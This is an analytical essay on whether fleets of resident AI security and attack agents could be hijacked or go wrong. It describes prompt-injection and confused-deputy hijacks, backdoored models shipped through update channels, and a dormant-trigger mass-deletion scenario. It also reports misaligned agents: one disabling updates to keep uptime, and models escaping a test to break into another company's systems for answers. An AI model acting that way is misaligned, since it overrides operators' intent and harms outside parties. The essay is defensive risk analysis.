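# Could Security Agents on Every Device Become a Platform for Attack?

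## What resident security agents are and how a fleet could be turned

A resident security agent is a program that stays permanently on a device to protect or test it, with authority to act there. Most company laptops and servers already have at least one. A fleet is all the agents that one operator runs or one vendor supplies. Some defenders now propose a more aggressive kind of fleet, in which AI programs on every device attack their own organisation so that it can fix its weaknesses before an intruder finds them.

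An intruder normally has to get onto a machine, gain authority there, bring in tools and find a way to the next machine. The worry about this proposal is that a fleet of attacking programs already has access, authority and tools on every device. Fabian (2026), the head of Google's red teams, urges companies in *The Evolving Role of the Red Team* to build their own attacking agents, but warns that the tooling they set up for agents will benefit malicious agents equally.

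### Sensors, management tools and attack agents

The most familiar resident agent is the sensor used for endpoint detection and response, where an endpoint is a laptop, server or similar device. The sensor watches what runs on the device, reports to a central service and responds when it detects an attack. Microsoft lists antivirus scans, limits on which applications may run, and isolation of the device from the network as responses available in its product Defender for Endpoint. Microsoft's *Investigate entities on devices using live response* explains that security staff can also open a remote shell, a command line operated from another computer, and use it to run scripts on the device. Microsoft has since added isolation to the product's automatic defences.

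Isolation also illustrates the control channel, the path by which a fleet receives commands, updates and settings. An isolated laptop loses the rest of the network but keeps its connection to the Defender service, according to Microsoft's *Explain device actions*. The service needs that connection to keep monitoring the laptop, but the connection also lets whoever holds the control channel reach a device that nobody else can.

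Management tools do more routine work but have, if anything, more power. An IT department uses them to install applications, change settings, run scripts and erase lost or stolen machines, all from one console. Microsoft Intune is a common example.

Both kinds of software are in wide use. MeriTalk's *CISA's CDM Chief Cites Major Progress in EDR Deployment* reported that in June 2026 an official of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) announced that CISA had finished its work to help federal agencies deploy endpoint detection. In Britain, 81% of businesses have up-to-date malware protection, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026). That figure includes plain antivirus programs, which do much less than a full sensor, and only 30% of the businesses monitor what their users do.

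Attack agents are newer. They automate penetration testing, in which someone tries to break into a system with its owner's permission, and red teaming, in which a group plays the part of a real adversary over a longer exercise. Both have long been accepted parts of defence, as *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) notes, but an AI agent can now do much of the work. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, memory and credentials so that it can act in several steps. *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), from the US standards institute NIST, defines the term in much the same way. For instance, an AI agent told to keep a server running might read the server's logs, work out which service has failed and restart it, without anyone approving each step.

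An attack agent also needs a scope, meaning the systems it may touch and the actions it may take on them. A bank might let an agent break into office laptops at night but forbid it from touching the payment servers.

Agents that carry out attacks are already common. *Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team* (Pasquini, Bazyli and colleagues, 2026) examined twelve popular open-source systems and described automated penetration testing as a commodity. Security companies also build their own. Rapid7's *Formalizing Red Teaming Offensive Methodology as a Multi-Agent AI Architecture* describes one that covers an engagement from scoping to the final report. But in the typical design that Pasquini and colleagues describe, the agent runs on the operator's machine, not on the remote target it attacks.

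The closest thing on the market to a resident attack agent is a product that Picus Security launched in November 2026. Lagonsin (2026) reported in *Picus launches autonomous penetration testing with controls* that it reads a customer's live network, chooses techniques and targets, and links them into attack paths that can end in stolen credentials or the takeover of a whole Windows domain. It runs on the agent that Picus customers have already installed. The customer approves the scope and techniques before a test begins and can stop it with a kill switch. Fixed rules block destructive actions regardless of what the system discovers. Customers who want more predictable behaviour can restrict it to a library of techniques that Picus has already tested. The fully agentic mode is in early access.

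As of late 2026, the full fleet is a proposal, though parts of it are on sale. Picus sells tests that a customer defines and launches, whereas the proposal calls for a permanent attacker on every machine that also repairs the flaws it finds. Automated repair is still a forecast. *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, an essay on the security writer Bruce Schneier's website, places the "self-healing network" in the last of several future phases. A later essay on the same site, *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, imagines AI agents that continuously scan software and patch flaws as they find them, and places them in "a truly optimistic future". Fabian advises red teams to start by automating single pieces of their manual exercises.

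### Three ways to turn a fleet

The most direct way to turn a fleet is to take over the system that controls it. Someone who steals an administrator's password to the console, or slips malicious code into an update, can command every device that trusts that source. In March 2026, CISA (2026) warned US organisations about the misuse of legitimate management software after an attack on the medical technology firm Stryker. The compromise of the vulnerability scanner Trivy was another attack of this kind. Neither required a sophisticated AI agent on the devices. AI adds a variant in which the model itself has a planted backdoor, a hidden behaviour that some trigger switches on. If a vendor ships such a model to its whole fleet, the backdoor arrives through the control channel like any other update.

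An attacker can also hijack individual agents without compromising the centre. One method is prompt injection, which means placing text where an AI agent will read it and obey it as an instruction. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with cyber agencies from the other four Five Eyes countries, gives the example of a phishing email whose text gets an email-monitoring agent to download malware. Attack agents are exposed to this because their work consists of reading material on machines that may belong to an enemy. Pasquini and colleagues showed that someone who controls only the target of a test can manipulate the agent attacking it, even without injecting an explicit instruction.

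A hijack may need even less than that. In another of the Directorate's scenarios, an organisation gives an AI agent broad write access so that it can patch all company devices. A malicious insider asks it to apply the patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it and nothing checks whether this person may give the order. Security engineers call such an agent a confused deputy, meaning a program with high authority that acts for someone with low authority. Malware on the same device can also steal the secret key an agent uses to prove its identity, and then pose as that agent. The risk is greater when an organisation shares one key among many agents.

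The last way a fleet could be turned involves no attacker. An agent is misaligned when it pursues something other than what its operator intends, and a misaligned agent may exceed its scope even if no one has tampered with its software or stolen its keys. The Directorate gives the example of an agent that disables security updates because it has to maximise a system's uptime and updates cause reboots. In a real case from July 2026, OpenAI models under test left their test environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, to obtain the solution to the test, according to GovTechReview's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence* (2026). OpenAI had deliberately left the usual safeguards off. Cisco Talos, the network company's security research group, points out that an agent may also destroy or expose data by accident while successfully completing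 its task.

Pasquini and colleagues argue that if an adversary could push an agent into an unsafe state, the agent might also reach that state through a hallucination or a planning error, so a system that contains a manipulated agent will also contain a mistaken one. This seems right about containment, meaning limits that hold whatever the model does, but it does not apply to every defence. A filter that removes hostile text from an agent's input makes hijacking harder but does not prevent the agent's own mistakes.

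This list excludes the misuse of tools that criminals can already get. For example, criminals have used HexStrike-AI, a platform for red teams, to scan thousands of internet addresses in parallel, according to *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026). Such misuse would happen whether or not a particular company put attack agents on its laptops, so it has little bearing on whether that company should.

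### Broadcast and peer-to-peer spread

People who worry about hijacked fleets often describe them as worms, which are programs that copy themselves from machine to machine without human help. In *Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past*, Healey (2026) recalls working on the security team of an investment bank in January 2003, when the worm SQL Slammer spread so widely that the bank cut off its internet access for a week while staff patched the flaw. Not every worm had a hostile purpose. Later that year, Welchia removed another worm and tried to install the missing patch. Worms spread from peer to peer, so each compromised machine has to find the next one, reach it over the network and get in.

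Whoever holds a turned fleet's control channel can instead broadcast one command directly to every device, without the devices having to contact each other. Botnet operators control large numbers of compromised devices in the same way. A single order can make thousands of home cameras flood the same website with traffic.

Suppose a fleet has 10,000 devices. A broadcast command reaches every device that is switched on, delayed only by delivery time. Peer-to-peer spread depends on the reproduction number, the average number of further devices that one compromised device compromises. If it is two, and targets do not run short, a single compromised device leads to more than 10,000 in thirteen rounds. If it is one half, the outbreak dies out after two devices on average, counting the first. Barriers between parts of a network can push the reproduction number below one, the threshold under which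 outbreaks die out. Broadcast has no such threshold, and barriers do little against it because they deliberately let its channel through.

Broadcast can also reach across organisations, because a vendor's channel reaches all of its customers. Sophos, a security vendor, reports in *AI Security 2026* (2026) that it has more than 625,000 customer organisations. They will not all run the same product, but the figure shows how large a fleet connected through one vendor can be.

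An attack may combine the two. An intruder could hijack one agent, move from device to device until he reaches an administrator's computer, and broadcast from there. AI agents also add peer-to-peer spread that needs no software flaw. Where agents take instructions or findings from one another, a compromised agent can pass a malicious plan to others that trust it. The Directorate lists this as a risk. A fleet whose agents communicate is therefore a propagation substrate, meaning installed software through which compromise can pass from device to device.

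Many devices can also fail together without either kind of spread. If 10,000 agents run the same model with the same settings and meet the same unusual situation on the same morning, they may all make the same mistake. This is called correlated failure, and from the outside it would look much like an attack.

### What would count as making things worse

The question is whether a fleet raises total expected harm compared with the same organisation without it. Showing that someone could turn the fleet doesn't answer this, because someone can turn almost any powerful software and organisations without attack agents often suffer intrusions too. In the year that the DSIT survey covers, 43% of UK businesses identified a breach or attack.

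To put this more exactly, let *B* be the harm that the organisation can expect in a year from ordinary intrusions without the fleet, and *b* the harm it can expect from them with the fleet at work. Let *q* be the yearly probability that the fleet turns, by any of the routes above, and *L* the average extra loss when it does. The fleet makes things worse when

*q* × *L* > *B* − *b*.

Damage from tests that stay within scope, such as a crashed server, belongs on the left side as well.

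In an invented example, ordinary intrusions cost a firm £1 million in an average year, the fleet halves that cost, and a turned fleet would cost an extra £100 million. The savings equal the expected cost of a turned fleet when *q*, the yearly chance of that event, is 0.5%, or once in two hundred years on average. The fleet would lower the firm's expected losses if *q* were 0.1% and raise them if it were 2%, but no firm can learn from a few quiet years of its own which figure is right.

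The right side of the inequality is also hard to measure. In the DSIT survey, the median reported cost of a business's most disruptive breach was £0, and the 95th percentile was £4,000, or £10,000 for medium and large businesses. The statisticians caution that very costly incidents are rare and that a survey of this size measures them badly. Those incidents probably make up much of *B*, so a comparison of typical years would leave much of it out.

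"The same organisation without it" still has defences, and its software can still do harm, because it already has sensors that can run scripts and management tools that can erase machines. Someone who takes over the management console can do enormous damage today, and that damage is part of *B*. Only the abilities that the attack agents add count against them: finding new weaknesses, collecting credentials and reaching machines that the console does not manage. When the attack function runs on an existing agent, as in the Picus product, the organisation has no new program to defend, but the existing control channel carries more authority.

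Cisco Talos proposes that any AI agent, if compromised, should expose no more than a compromised user would. This standard is reasonable for an assistant that sorts invoices, but an attack agent will struggle to meet it because its job is to do what an ordinary user cannot.

Finally, total harm includes harm outside the company. A turned fleet could attack customers, suppliers or strangers, much as a test reached the systems of Hugging Face, which had no part in it. A company that counts only its own losses in *L* may install a fleet that pays for itself but makes others less safe.

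## The case for putting attack agents on every device

The idea of releasing programs that maintain computers automatically is almost as old as the computer virus. In 1983 Fred Cohen, a student at the University of Southern California, realised that a program could spread by copying itself into other programs. His professor suggested the name "virus", according to Zandi's *Computer Virus* (2014). Cohen spent years working on defences, but in 1991 he also published an argument for benevolent viruses. His standard example was a maintenance virus, which deletes old files, frees disk space and checks for errors. In Alive Magazine's *Interview with Fred Cohen*, he said that such viruses do only what people would otherwise do by hand, and save further labour by distributing themselves.

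According to IT World Canada's *Viruses*, Cohen also imagined programs that would move around a network and recruit hardware as needed, so that they would outlast any machine they ran on. But WeLiveSecurity's *worms and leeches* (2008) reports that anti-malware researchers generally react to benevolent viruses with distaste or worse.

In the mid-2000s, Dave Aitel, the founder of the security company Immunity, proposed "nematodes", worms that would break into an organisation's machines for the organisation's own benefit. They would stay within an authorised map of its network, which served the same purpose as scope does now. Because they would attack machines, nematodes were closer to penetration testing and today's attack agents than Cohen's viruses, which tidied disks.

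### Defenders that live on military devices

The most developed argument for keeping an autonomous defender on the device comes from a NATO research group that worked from 2016 to 2019. Its most prominent author was Alexander Kott of the US Army Research Laboratory. *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture Release 2.0* (Kott, Théron and colleagues, 2018) considers a single military vehicle with malware already on its computers. A remote security team cannot help because the enemy may be jamming the radio, or the crew may be keeping radio silence to avoid detection. The crew, if there is one, probably lacks the skill or time to fight malware, so the vehicle needs a program on board that can do it.

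They illustrate this with an invented attack. Malware enters a vehicle's management system from infected maintenance equipment and begins to scan for other systems. The agent on the management system detects the scan and warns the agents elsewhere in the vehicle. The malware still gets into the battle management system, but the agent there detects an unauthorised change to a settings file. When the malware tries the communications system, the attack stalls because the agent there has already set the system to refuse such changes.

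Kott (2023), in *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent*, describes the agent as "a doer, not merely a watcher". It can stop processes, reinstall software and delete files, and Kott compares it to a robot that "by necessity, must be given a chain saw". He accepts that it may break the computer it defends, and says users must weigh this risk against what they would lose if it did nothing. He also thinks a human who intervenes while the agent is fighting an attack will usually make things worse, like a passenger who grabs the wheel of a self-driving car when a pedestrian steps out. In his view, people should control the agent by setting its goals, choosing its training data and testing it beforehand, and should adjust it later at their own pace.

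The NATO work addresses the possibility that agents will be captured. In *When Autonomous Intelligent Goodware will Fight Autonomous Intelligent Malware*, Théron and Kott (2019) expect enemy malware to attack the agents first. Kott and colleagues warn in their architecture report that a captured agent could feed the others information that leaves them more exposed, and that an enemy could slip fake agents into the group. They recommend a security chip that checks the agent's software when the device starts. The chip cannot detect later tampering, so they also call for new techniques to check agents while they run.

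*Toward Intelligent Autonomous Agents for Cyber Defense* (Kott, Thomas and colleagues, 2018), an earlier workshop report, discusses what would happen if an agent spread from its own network to a wider one. It judges risk by impact (the harm an agent could do) and reach (how far that harm could extend), and recommends that reach never exceed what the mission needs. It also suggests that an agent might destroy itself, and perhaps its device, if anything alters its rules. That could make sense for a drone about to be captured, but on company laptops it would give an intruder a simple way to remove the defence or wreck the laptops.

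This work supports only half of the proposal for a fleet of attack agents. Its agents live on the device, but their job is to defeat malware that has already arrived. Kott and colleagues say explicitly that the agents are not meant to find and fix flaws in friendly software. They also justify the risk by arguing that the alternative for a military may be death or destruction at enemy hands, and a company that sells insurance can't make that argument.

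The other half, finding and fixing flaws automatically, originated in the Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest between automated systems held in 2016 by the US defence research agency DARPA. Ko (2020) recounts in *Cyber Autonomy* that the machines found, proved and corrected flaws in their own software in real time, and also attacked rival teams' machines.

### The argument today

The modern case starts with attackers' use of automation. In their October 2025 essay on Schneier on Security, Heather Adkins, Gadi Evron and Bruce Schneier describe a criminal who used Anthropic's model Claude to explore networks, break in, collect credentials, choose which data to steal and decide how much money to demand. Fabian expects ransomware gangs to adopt such agents sooner than spies. A spy can lose access that took months to win if an agent blunders, while a gang that attacks thousands of targets loses little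 from one failure. He adds that an agent can often finish its work before a human analyst can read the alert.

Defenders also have less time to repair flaws than they used to. An organisation could once assume that days or weeks would pass between the announcement of a flaw and its widespread use in attacks. Adkins, Evron and Schneier say this is no longer true. The experimental worm in Guan, Blanchard and colleagues' *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) used public advisories to exploit three flaws that emerged after its model's training had ended.

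Human testing is too infrequent to keep up with new weaknesses. If a company hires testers once a year and weaknesses appear at random times, a new weakness exists for six months on average before anyone looks for it. With an automated tester that runs every night, the average is twelve hours. These averages don't include the extra time for weaknesses that a test misses, and one human tester may miss many.

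The argument for covering every device is that a program running on a device can find weaknesses that a scan from outside can miss. Fabian notes that most organisations have weak passwords, credentials left on disks and accounts with too much authority, and that AI agents are very good at finding and using them. A laptop in a finance department, for example, might have a server password saved in a text file. A scanner elsewhere on the network would find no way into the laptop and report nothing. A program on the laptop could find the file, try the password and prove that anyone who takes over the laptop can also take over the server. Defenders can install such a program before an intruder arrives, which is part of what Fabian means when he says that they have the advantage of knowing their own environment.

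Patching the flaws that agents find would then provide lasting protection. Schneier argues in an April 2026 essay on Schneier on Security that finding flaws is worth more to defenders than to attackers, because once a defender patches a flaw, attackers can never use it again. If defensive AI systems share what they find, one discovery can protect everyone who uses the same software. Adkins, Evron and Schneier add that organisations could write their own patches for commercial products without waiting for the vendor. None of this requires a program that spreads by itself, which Schneier called a stupid idea in *Benevolent Worms* (Schneier on Security).

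Schneier, one of the most prominent advocates of self-healing networks, is less confident about patching than about finding flaws, since a patch needs wider testing and a better understanding of the system. He also treats the hijacking of defensive AI systems as an open problem. He expects attackers to infiltrate these systems and the networks they use to communicate, and he doubts that anyone will ever fully solve prompt injection.

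The full proposal combines these views. Neither essay proposes an agent on every device, and the agent that Fabian recommends runs in exercises. The combined case is that the savings from the fleet, *B* − *b* in the earlier inequality, are already large and will grow as attackers automate. It includes much less about *q*, the chance that the fleet becomes a platform for attack.

### Evidence that AI testers find real weaknesses

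The best evidence of benefit comes from a trial on a live network. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) had ten professionals and several AI agents carry out penetration tests on a large research university's computer science networks, which had about 8,000 machines. The professionals were paid $2,000 each and had up to ten hours of active testing. Each was given an ordinary student account and a virtual machine (a simulated computer). The AI agents used the same kind of virtual machine.

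Lin and colleagues also built their own system, ARTEMIS. A supervising model divides the work among sub-agents, which can investigate several targets at once, and a separate module checks their findings before submission. One version used only GPT-5, while the other used a mixture of models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Both versions ran for sixteen hours, but only the first ten counted. Each valid finding earned points for technical difficulty and severity, with more credit if the tester had exploited the weakness.

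| Tester | Submissions | Share valid | Score | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 13 | 100% | 111.4 | about $60 |
| ARTEMIS, mixed models | 11 | 82% | 95.2 | $59 |
| Second-best professional | 8 | 100% | 90.0 | about $60 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 11 | 55% | 53.2 | $18 |
| Lowest-scoring professional | 3 | 100% | 25.4 | about $60 |

The professionals' hourly cost is a typical US rate, not what the trial paid them. The mixed version of ARTEMIS took second place with nine valid findings, beating nine of the ten professionals, but it cost about as much as a person. Lin and colleagues emphasise the $18 version when they discuss cost, but that version finished in the middle of the field and almost half of its submissions were wrong. The trial used 2025 models, so it probably understates what an agent can do for the same money in late 2026.

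The people and the agents missed different things. Eight of the professionals found a way to control Windows machines through a graphical remote-access page, which ARTEMIS missed because it handles graphical interfaces badly. ARTEMIS also mistook some failed logins for successful ones. But both versions of ARTEMIS broke into an old server that no professional managed to exploit, because the professionals gave up when their browsers would not load its page.

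The results also support the complaint about occasional human tests. Together the professionals found 49 different weaknesses, but no individual found more than 13, about a quarter. Most of the 49 were each found by only one or two people. A company that hires one tester for a day should therefore expect to miss many weaknesses, and repeated automated tests could find some of those.

University staff fixed the weaknesses before the researchers published, which made the network safer. But the researchers counted weaknesses, not break-ins, and nobody knows how many of them an intruder would have used. The conditions were also easier than in a real attack, because the IT department knew about the test and approved actions that its defences would normally have blocked. With so few participants, the exact ranking means little. Even so, the trial is good evidence that an AI agent can do useful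 penetration testing on a large, working network.

### Whether the tester must live on the device

ARTEMIS did this from one virtual machine, without needing a permanent attack agent on any of the 8,000 target machines. A researcher watched it throughout, and the team could stop it by killing the program, shutting down its machine or cutting off its network connection. The trial therefore supports automated testing, but it isn't direct evidence for putting attack agents on every device.

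Most of the modern argument also gives no reason to put the tester on the device. Fast attackers and short repair times are reasons to test often, but a central system can test every night. Only the point about local credentials and settings favours a program inside the device, and even that program only has to collect information. A sensor already on the finance laptop could report the saved password to a central tester, which could then try it on the server. The laptop would need a program that can read files, which it probably has, but not one that can attack.

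One part of the ARTEMIS trial offers limited evidence that inside information would help an agent find weaknesses. Lin and colleagues took four weaknesses that the GPT-5 version had missed and gave it more or less detailed hints about them. It found all four at least once, which suggests that its main difficulty was knowing what to look for. However, the hints described the weaknesses, which is more than a resident agent would know when it starts, and the tested agent still worked from outside the target machines.

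Kott's argument for keeping an agent on the device is stronger, but it concerns defense rather than testing. A vehicle under attack with its radio jammed needs a defender on board at that moment, while a laptop that goes offline for a day can usually be tested the next day. Kott's argument applies more closely to devices that rarely connect to the company network, or that behave differently at home, because a central tester may never check the settings that matter.

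The central tester is also cheaper, at least with large models. The GPT-5 version of ARTEMIS cost $291 for its sixteen-hour run, or less than four cents for each machine in scope. At the same hourly rate, running a copy for one hour a night on each of 8,000 machines would cost about $146,000 a night. A resident agent has a smaller job and could use a cheaper model, so the difference would be smaller, but the ARTEMIS scores would then be weak evidence of how well it works.

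A fair test of whether it helps to put the agent on every device would run the same agent from a central machine and from inside each device on the same network. The central version would get the sensors' reports, and the test would count the serious weaknesses that only the on-device version found.

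## The case against, and the central alternative

Even if such a test favoured the agent on the device, many critics would still object to the fleet. Some hold that programs able to attack from every device are an attack platform, whatever their owner intends. Others accept both programs on every device and AI that can hack, but want to keep them separate, with ordinary management software on the devices and the hacking AI in a few places that people can monitor. People often conflate these positions, but they lead to different decisions. A company that holds the first view should not build the fleet at all, while one that holds the second can still do much of the same testing from those few places.

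### Schneier on worms with good intentions

The best-known precursor of the attack-platform view is Schneier's (2003) essay on Welchia, the worm that removed the Blaster worm and installed Microsoft's patch. He distinguishes the mechanism that spreads a worm from its payload, which is what it does on arrival. Welchia's payload was meant to help, but Schneier argues that this doesn't make it a good worm, because the problem is how worms spread.

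He argues that a good method of distributing software lets people choose the options they want, adapts the installation to each machine, is easy to stop or undo, and makes it easy to know which machines have what. A successful worm needs roughly the opposite traits. It runs without the user's permission, carries little code and keeps spreading until something halts it. Giving users more choice would therefore make a worm spread less well, while a quieter worm that is harder to contain would be a worse way to deliver patches.

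Schneier adds that every administrator who has distributed software automatically has at some point wrecked hundreds of machines by pressing one button. Those administrators could at least stop the process when they saw the problem, which the author of a worm cannot do.

Consent also matters legally. The security researcher Steve Bellovin pointed out in 2004 that even a well-written benevolent worm is illegal, because its writer is not an authorised user of the machine. He also wanted to choose when his computer was patched, because on some days, such as those just before the US tax deadline, he needs it working. A reader commenting on a 2008 post at Schneier on Security asked "What's so magical about consent?" and compared the owner of an unpatched server to someone who won't let the fire department put out their fire. That is a reasonable argument for compulsory patching, but it doesn't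 justify a worm that nobody can switch off.

Installing agents on a company's own fleet passes most of Schneier's tests, because the company owns the laptops, knows which ones have the agent and can uninstall it. His argument alone is therefore not a reason to reject resident attack agents. It still applies if an agent can copy itself onto machines outside the fleet, or if a hijacker gains control of the command that stops it.

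### Bontchev's twelve objections

In 1994, Bontchev collected a fuller set of objections in *Are "Good" Computer Viruses Still a Bad Idea?* Bontchev, who worked at the University of Hamburg's virus test centre, asked readers of Virus-L, an electronic forum, why they disliked the idea of a beneficial virus. He sorted their answers into twelve objections: six technical, four ethical or legal, and two psychological. The security company ESET later proposed checking government malware against a similar list. The same check works for attack agents, and the right-hand column below extends Bontchev's list to a fleet that a company installs on its own devices.

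| Objection | Problem with a "good" virus | In a company's own fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of control | Its author cannot choose where it goes | Solved until someone turns the fleet |
| Recognition | Anti-virus programs cannot tell it from a hostile virus | Remains, since an attack agent behaves like an intruder |
| Wasted resources | Copies use up memory, disk space and processor time | Remains, with the cost of running a model on top |
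| Bug containment | Its author cannot recall faulty copies | Solved while the control channel works |
| Compatibility | It may break other programs or interrupt urgent work | Remains |
| Effectiveness | An ordinary program could do the same job | Remains, if a central tester could do the job |
| Unauthorised changes | It alters other people's data | Mostly solved on devices the company owns |
| Copyright and ownership | Its changes may void technical support | Returns if agents patch a vendor's software |
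| Misuse | An attacker can alter it and use it as transport | Remains |
| Responsibility | It gives virus writers an excuse | Mostly solved |
| Trust | Users feel they have lost control of their machines | Remains for employees |
| Bad name | People reject anything called a virus | Solved by calling it a security agent |

Misuse is the objection closest to the worry about hijacked fleets. Bontchev raised it against Cohen's maintenance virus, which looked on each machine for a file showing that the owner had invited it. The virus checked only the file's name, and an attacker could easily have edited the virus to skip the check and do damage.

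Bontchev then tried to design a virus that would meet all twelve objections. An administrator who wanted the program would post a digitally signed invitation, and the program would prove its identity with a cryptographic key before entering. Signed messages could update the copies or tell them to shut down. His most successful existing example was the centralised anti-virus update. When a PC tries to log in to the company network with an old scanner, the server offers the new one, and if the user refuses, the PC stays off the network. WeLiveSecurity's *The Good Virus* (2011) says this is pretty much how the industry now works.

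Bontchev's answers to the objections turned his virus into a resident security agent with a control channel. His answer on misuse was to sign the program, which stops outsiders from forging it but doesn't stop someone who has the producer's signing key. He thought malicious code from the producer was no more likely than a trojan horse in Microsoft's word processor. That comparison is less reassuring now than it was in 1994, because the Trivy scanner has since been compromised.

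### The danger of running the same software everywhere

Nine days after his essay on Welchia, Schneier and six co-authors published a report on a different danger. *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) argued that the dominance of Windows, which then made up 94% of the consumer operating software sold in the United States, had turned the world's computers into a "reservoir of platforms from which to launch attacks". Worms such as Slammer spread quickly because the next machine was usually similar to the last. Geer and colleagues call the result a cascade failure. Spare machines protect against random faults, such as a dead disk, but not against an attack that works on all of them. The report recommends diversity, meaning different kinds of computers and operating systems.

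A fleet of attack agents could undo that diversity. Suppose half of a company's machines run Windows and the rest run macOS or Linux. A Windows worm could infect only the Windows machines. But if every machine runs the same attack agent under the same console, someone with the console password can reach all of them.

Schneier, who helped make the monoculture argument, later described several of its weaknesses. In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010), he says that one operating system locked down by experts is far more secure than two configured by less expert staff. He also thinks two systems provide hardly more diversity than one. *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (Birman and Schneider, 2009) defends a monoculture combined with automated diversity, in which the same software differs slightly from machine to machine. For example, a program might arrange its memory differently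 on each computer, so that an attack that works on one fails on the next. This is a good defense against someone exploiting a flaw, but it does nothing against someone who sends a valid command, because every version of the agent carries out valid commands.

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that agents sharing an AI model may fail together, so a second agent may be a poor backup for the first. Buying from several vendors helps less than one might hope. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) cites a comparison of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies.

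This also limits how well a fleet could watch itself. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) shows that AI monitors that share a model also share a blind spot, which extra copies do not remove. The standard formula for an average gives the size of the effect. If *N* monitors each make errors with variance *σ*², and the errors of any two have correlation *r*, the variance of their average is

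*σ*² × (*r* + (1 − *r*)/*N*).

With *r* at 0.3, ten monitors reduce the variance to 37% of a single monitor's. Ten thousand reduce it only to 30%.

### Mass damage without a worm

Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, combines these worries into one scenario. He calls it Order 66, after the command in *Star Wars* that turns an army of clone soldiers against its own commanders. The soldiers all carry a hidden implant, so the order can be given openly.

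In his example, a company gives the same AI agent to its developers, its automated build machines and its cloud administrators. A popular add-on for the agent contains a dormant rule: when a certain combination of subjects comes up, pass the message on, then delete every code repository and backup within reach. Nothing happens for months, until someone, not necessarily the person who planted the rule, puts that combination into a routine email about an outage. Agents that can only draft text delete nothing, but others have cloud credentials, and if those credentials also open the backups, the company may have nothing left to restore.

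The agents in this example forward the message, but they don't have to. The add-on has already put the rule on every agent, and the attacker can email everyone. Matsuoka distinguishes three ways to reach a whole population of agents:

- The rule arrives inside a shared model or add-on, and a broadcast message activates it.
- The rule enters after release, through shared memory or settings, and a later message activates it.
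- Agents pass the rule or the message to one another, as a worm would.

However the rule travels, the attack succeeds only if the rule survives until something triggers it, the agent has real authority over something valuable, and the company fails to contain the damage and recover. Matsuoka uses this structure to work out which sets of controls would block every route. He also calculates how two groups of agents could together sustain an outbreak that neither would sustain alone.

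Researchers have demonstrated many parts of the chain separately, but Matsuoka found no public incident that completes it in the evidence he reviewed, up to 5 August 2026. The closest real case of common distribution that he describes dates from July 2025, when an attacker slipped an instruction to delete local files and cloud resources into an official release of Amazon's coding assistant, Amazon Q. The instruction did not run because it contained a syntax error. Matsuoka also warns that evidence for every link does not show that the chain has occurred, or that each link would be as likely in combination as in its own experiment.

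His argument is therefore more relevant to *L*, the loss when a fleet turns, than to *q*, the yearly chance that it does. It is still worrying for attack agents. Matsuoka regards limits on authority, enforced outside the model, as one of the most reliable protections, because an agent cannot delete what it has no permission to touch. But an attack agent's job includes finding credentials and access that nobody gave it.

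### Patch management instead of worms

The clearest early statement of the central alternative, installing patch-management software with permission, is in *White Worms Don't Work* (Weaver and Ellis, 2006). The paper defines a white worm as one that its author releases with allegedly benign intent and that gets in through a flaw. It leaves out programs that enter with permission, because anyone who may lawfully install a program on a machine can install a patch-management client, a small program that receives and applies patches and network filters. Releasing a worm without that right is a crime, so a worm is the wrong tool in either case.

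Weaver and Ellis also argue that patch management updates machines better than a worm would. Unlike a worm, a patch-management server already has a list of its machines. It can also open connections in advance and send the same data to every machine at once, so they conclude that it can match or exceed the speed of the fastest worm theoretically possible. It updates every machine that has the client and no others, and administrators can test it more easily because its behaviour is more predictable. To keep coverage complete, the network can refuse any machine that lacks the required software.

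Patch management requires extra software, testing and company-wide policies, but Weaver and Ellis point out that a well-run company needs it anyway. They also concede that neither patch management nor white worms can reliably recover a machine that malware has taken over, because malware often disables the machine's defences.

Their criticism of Aitel's nematodes also applies to resident attack agents. A nematode was supposed to attack only addresses on an authorised map, but many private networks use the same ranges of addresses. If an infected laptop moves to another organisation's network, the nematode may find addresses there that look permitted. An attack agent on a consultant's laptop could make the same mistake in a client's office if its scope were just a list of addresses. A central tester avoids this error because it doesn't move between networks.

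The argument is strongest for repair. If a company can put an attack agent on a laptop, it can also send that laptop a patch without breaking in first. But patch management only delivers fixes that already exist, and it cannot find the saved password on the finance laptop or an unreported flaw.

*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* offers a modern way to fill that gap. The paper argues that safety training and filters will not stop criminals who run their own models, so defenders must learn to attack as well as criminals do. It proposes confining the attacking agents to audited cyber ranges (isolated practice networks) and distilling what they learn into agents that can only defend. Existing systems already tend to divide the work this way. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) found that defensive agents mostly get lower-risk tasks, such as sorting alerts or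 applying predefined fixes, while offensive agents more often chain steps into a complete attack.

Agents in a cyber range could find flaws in widely used software, but they would not see the password on the company's finance laptop unless someone had copied it into the range. Finding such things requires a tester with access to the company's live systems, as ARTEMIS had, even if the tester runs from only one machine.

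### What a thief gains from a fast channel

Weaver and Ellis list the costs of patch management but do not consider what happens if an attacker takes control of the system. The attacker would gain every advantage they describe. He wouldn't have to search for targets, because the server already has a list of machines, and his malicious update could reach them faster than any worm. Even the rule that keeps unprotected machines off the network would help him, since an employee who removed the client to escape the attack would lose network access.

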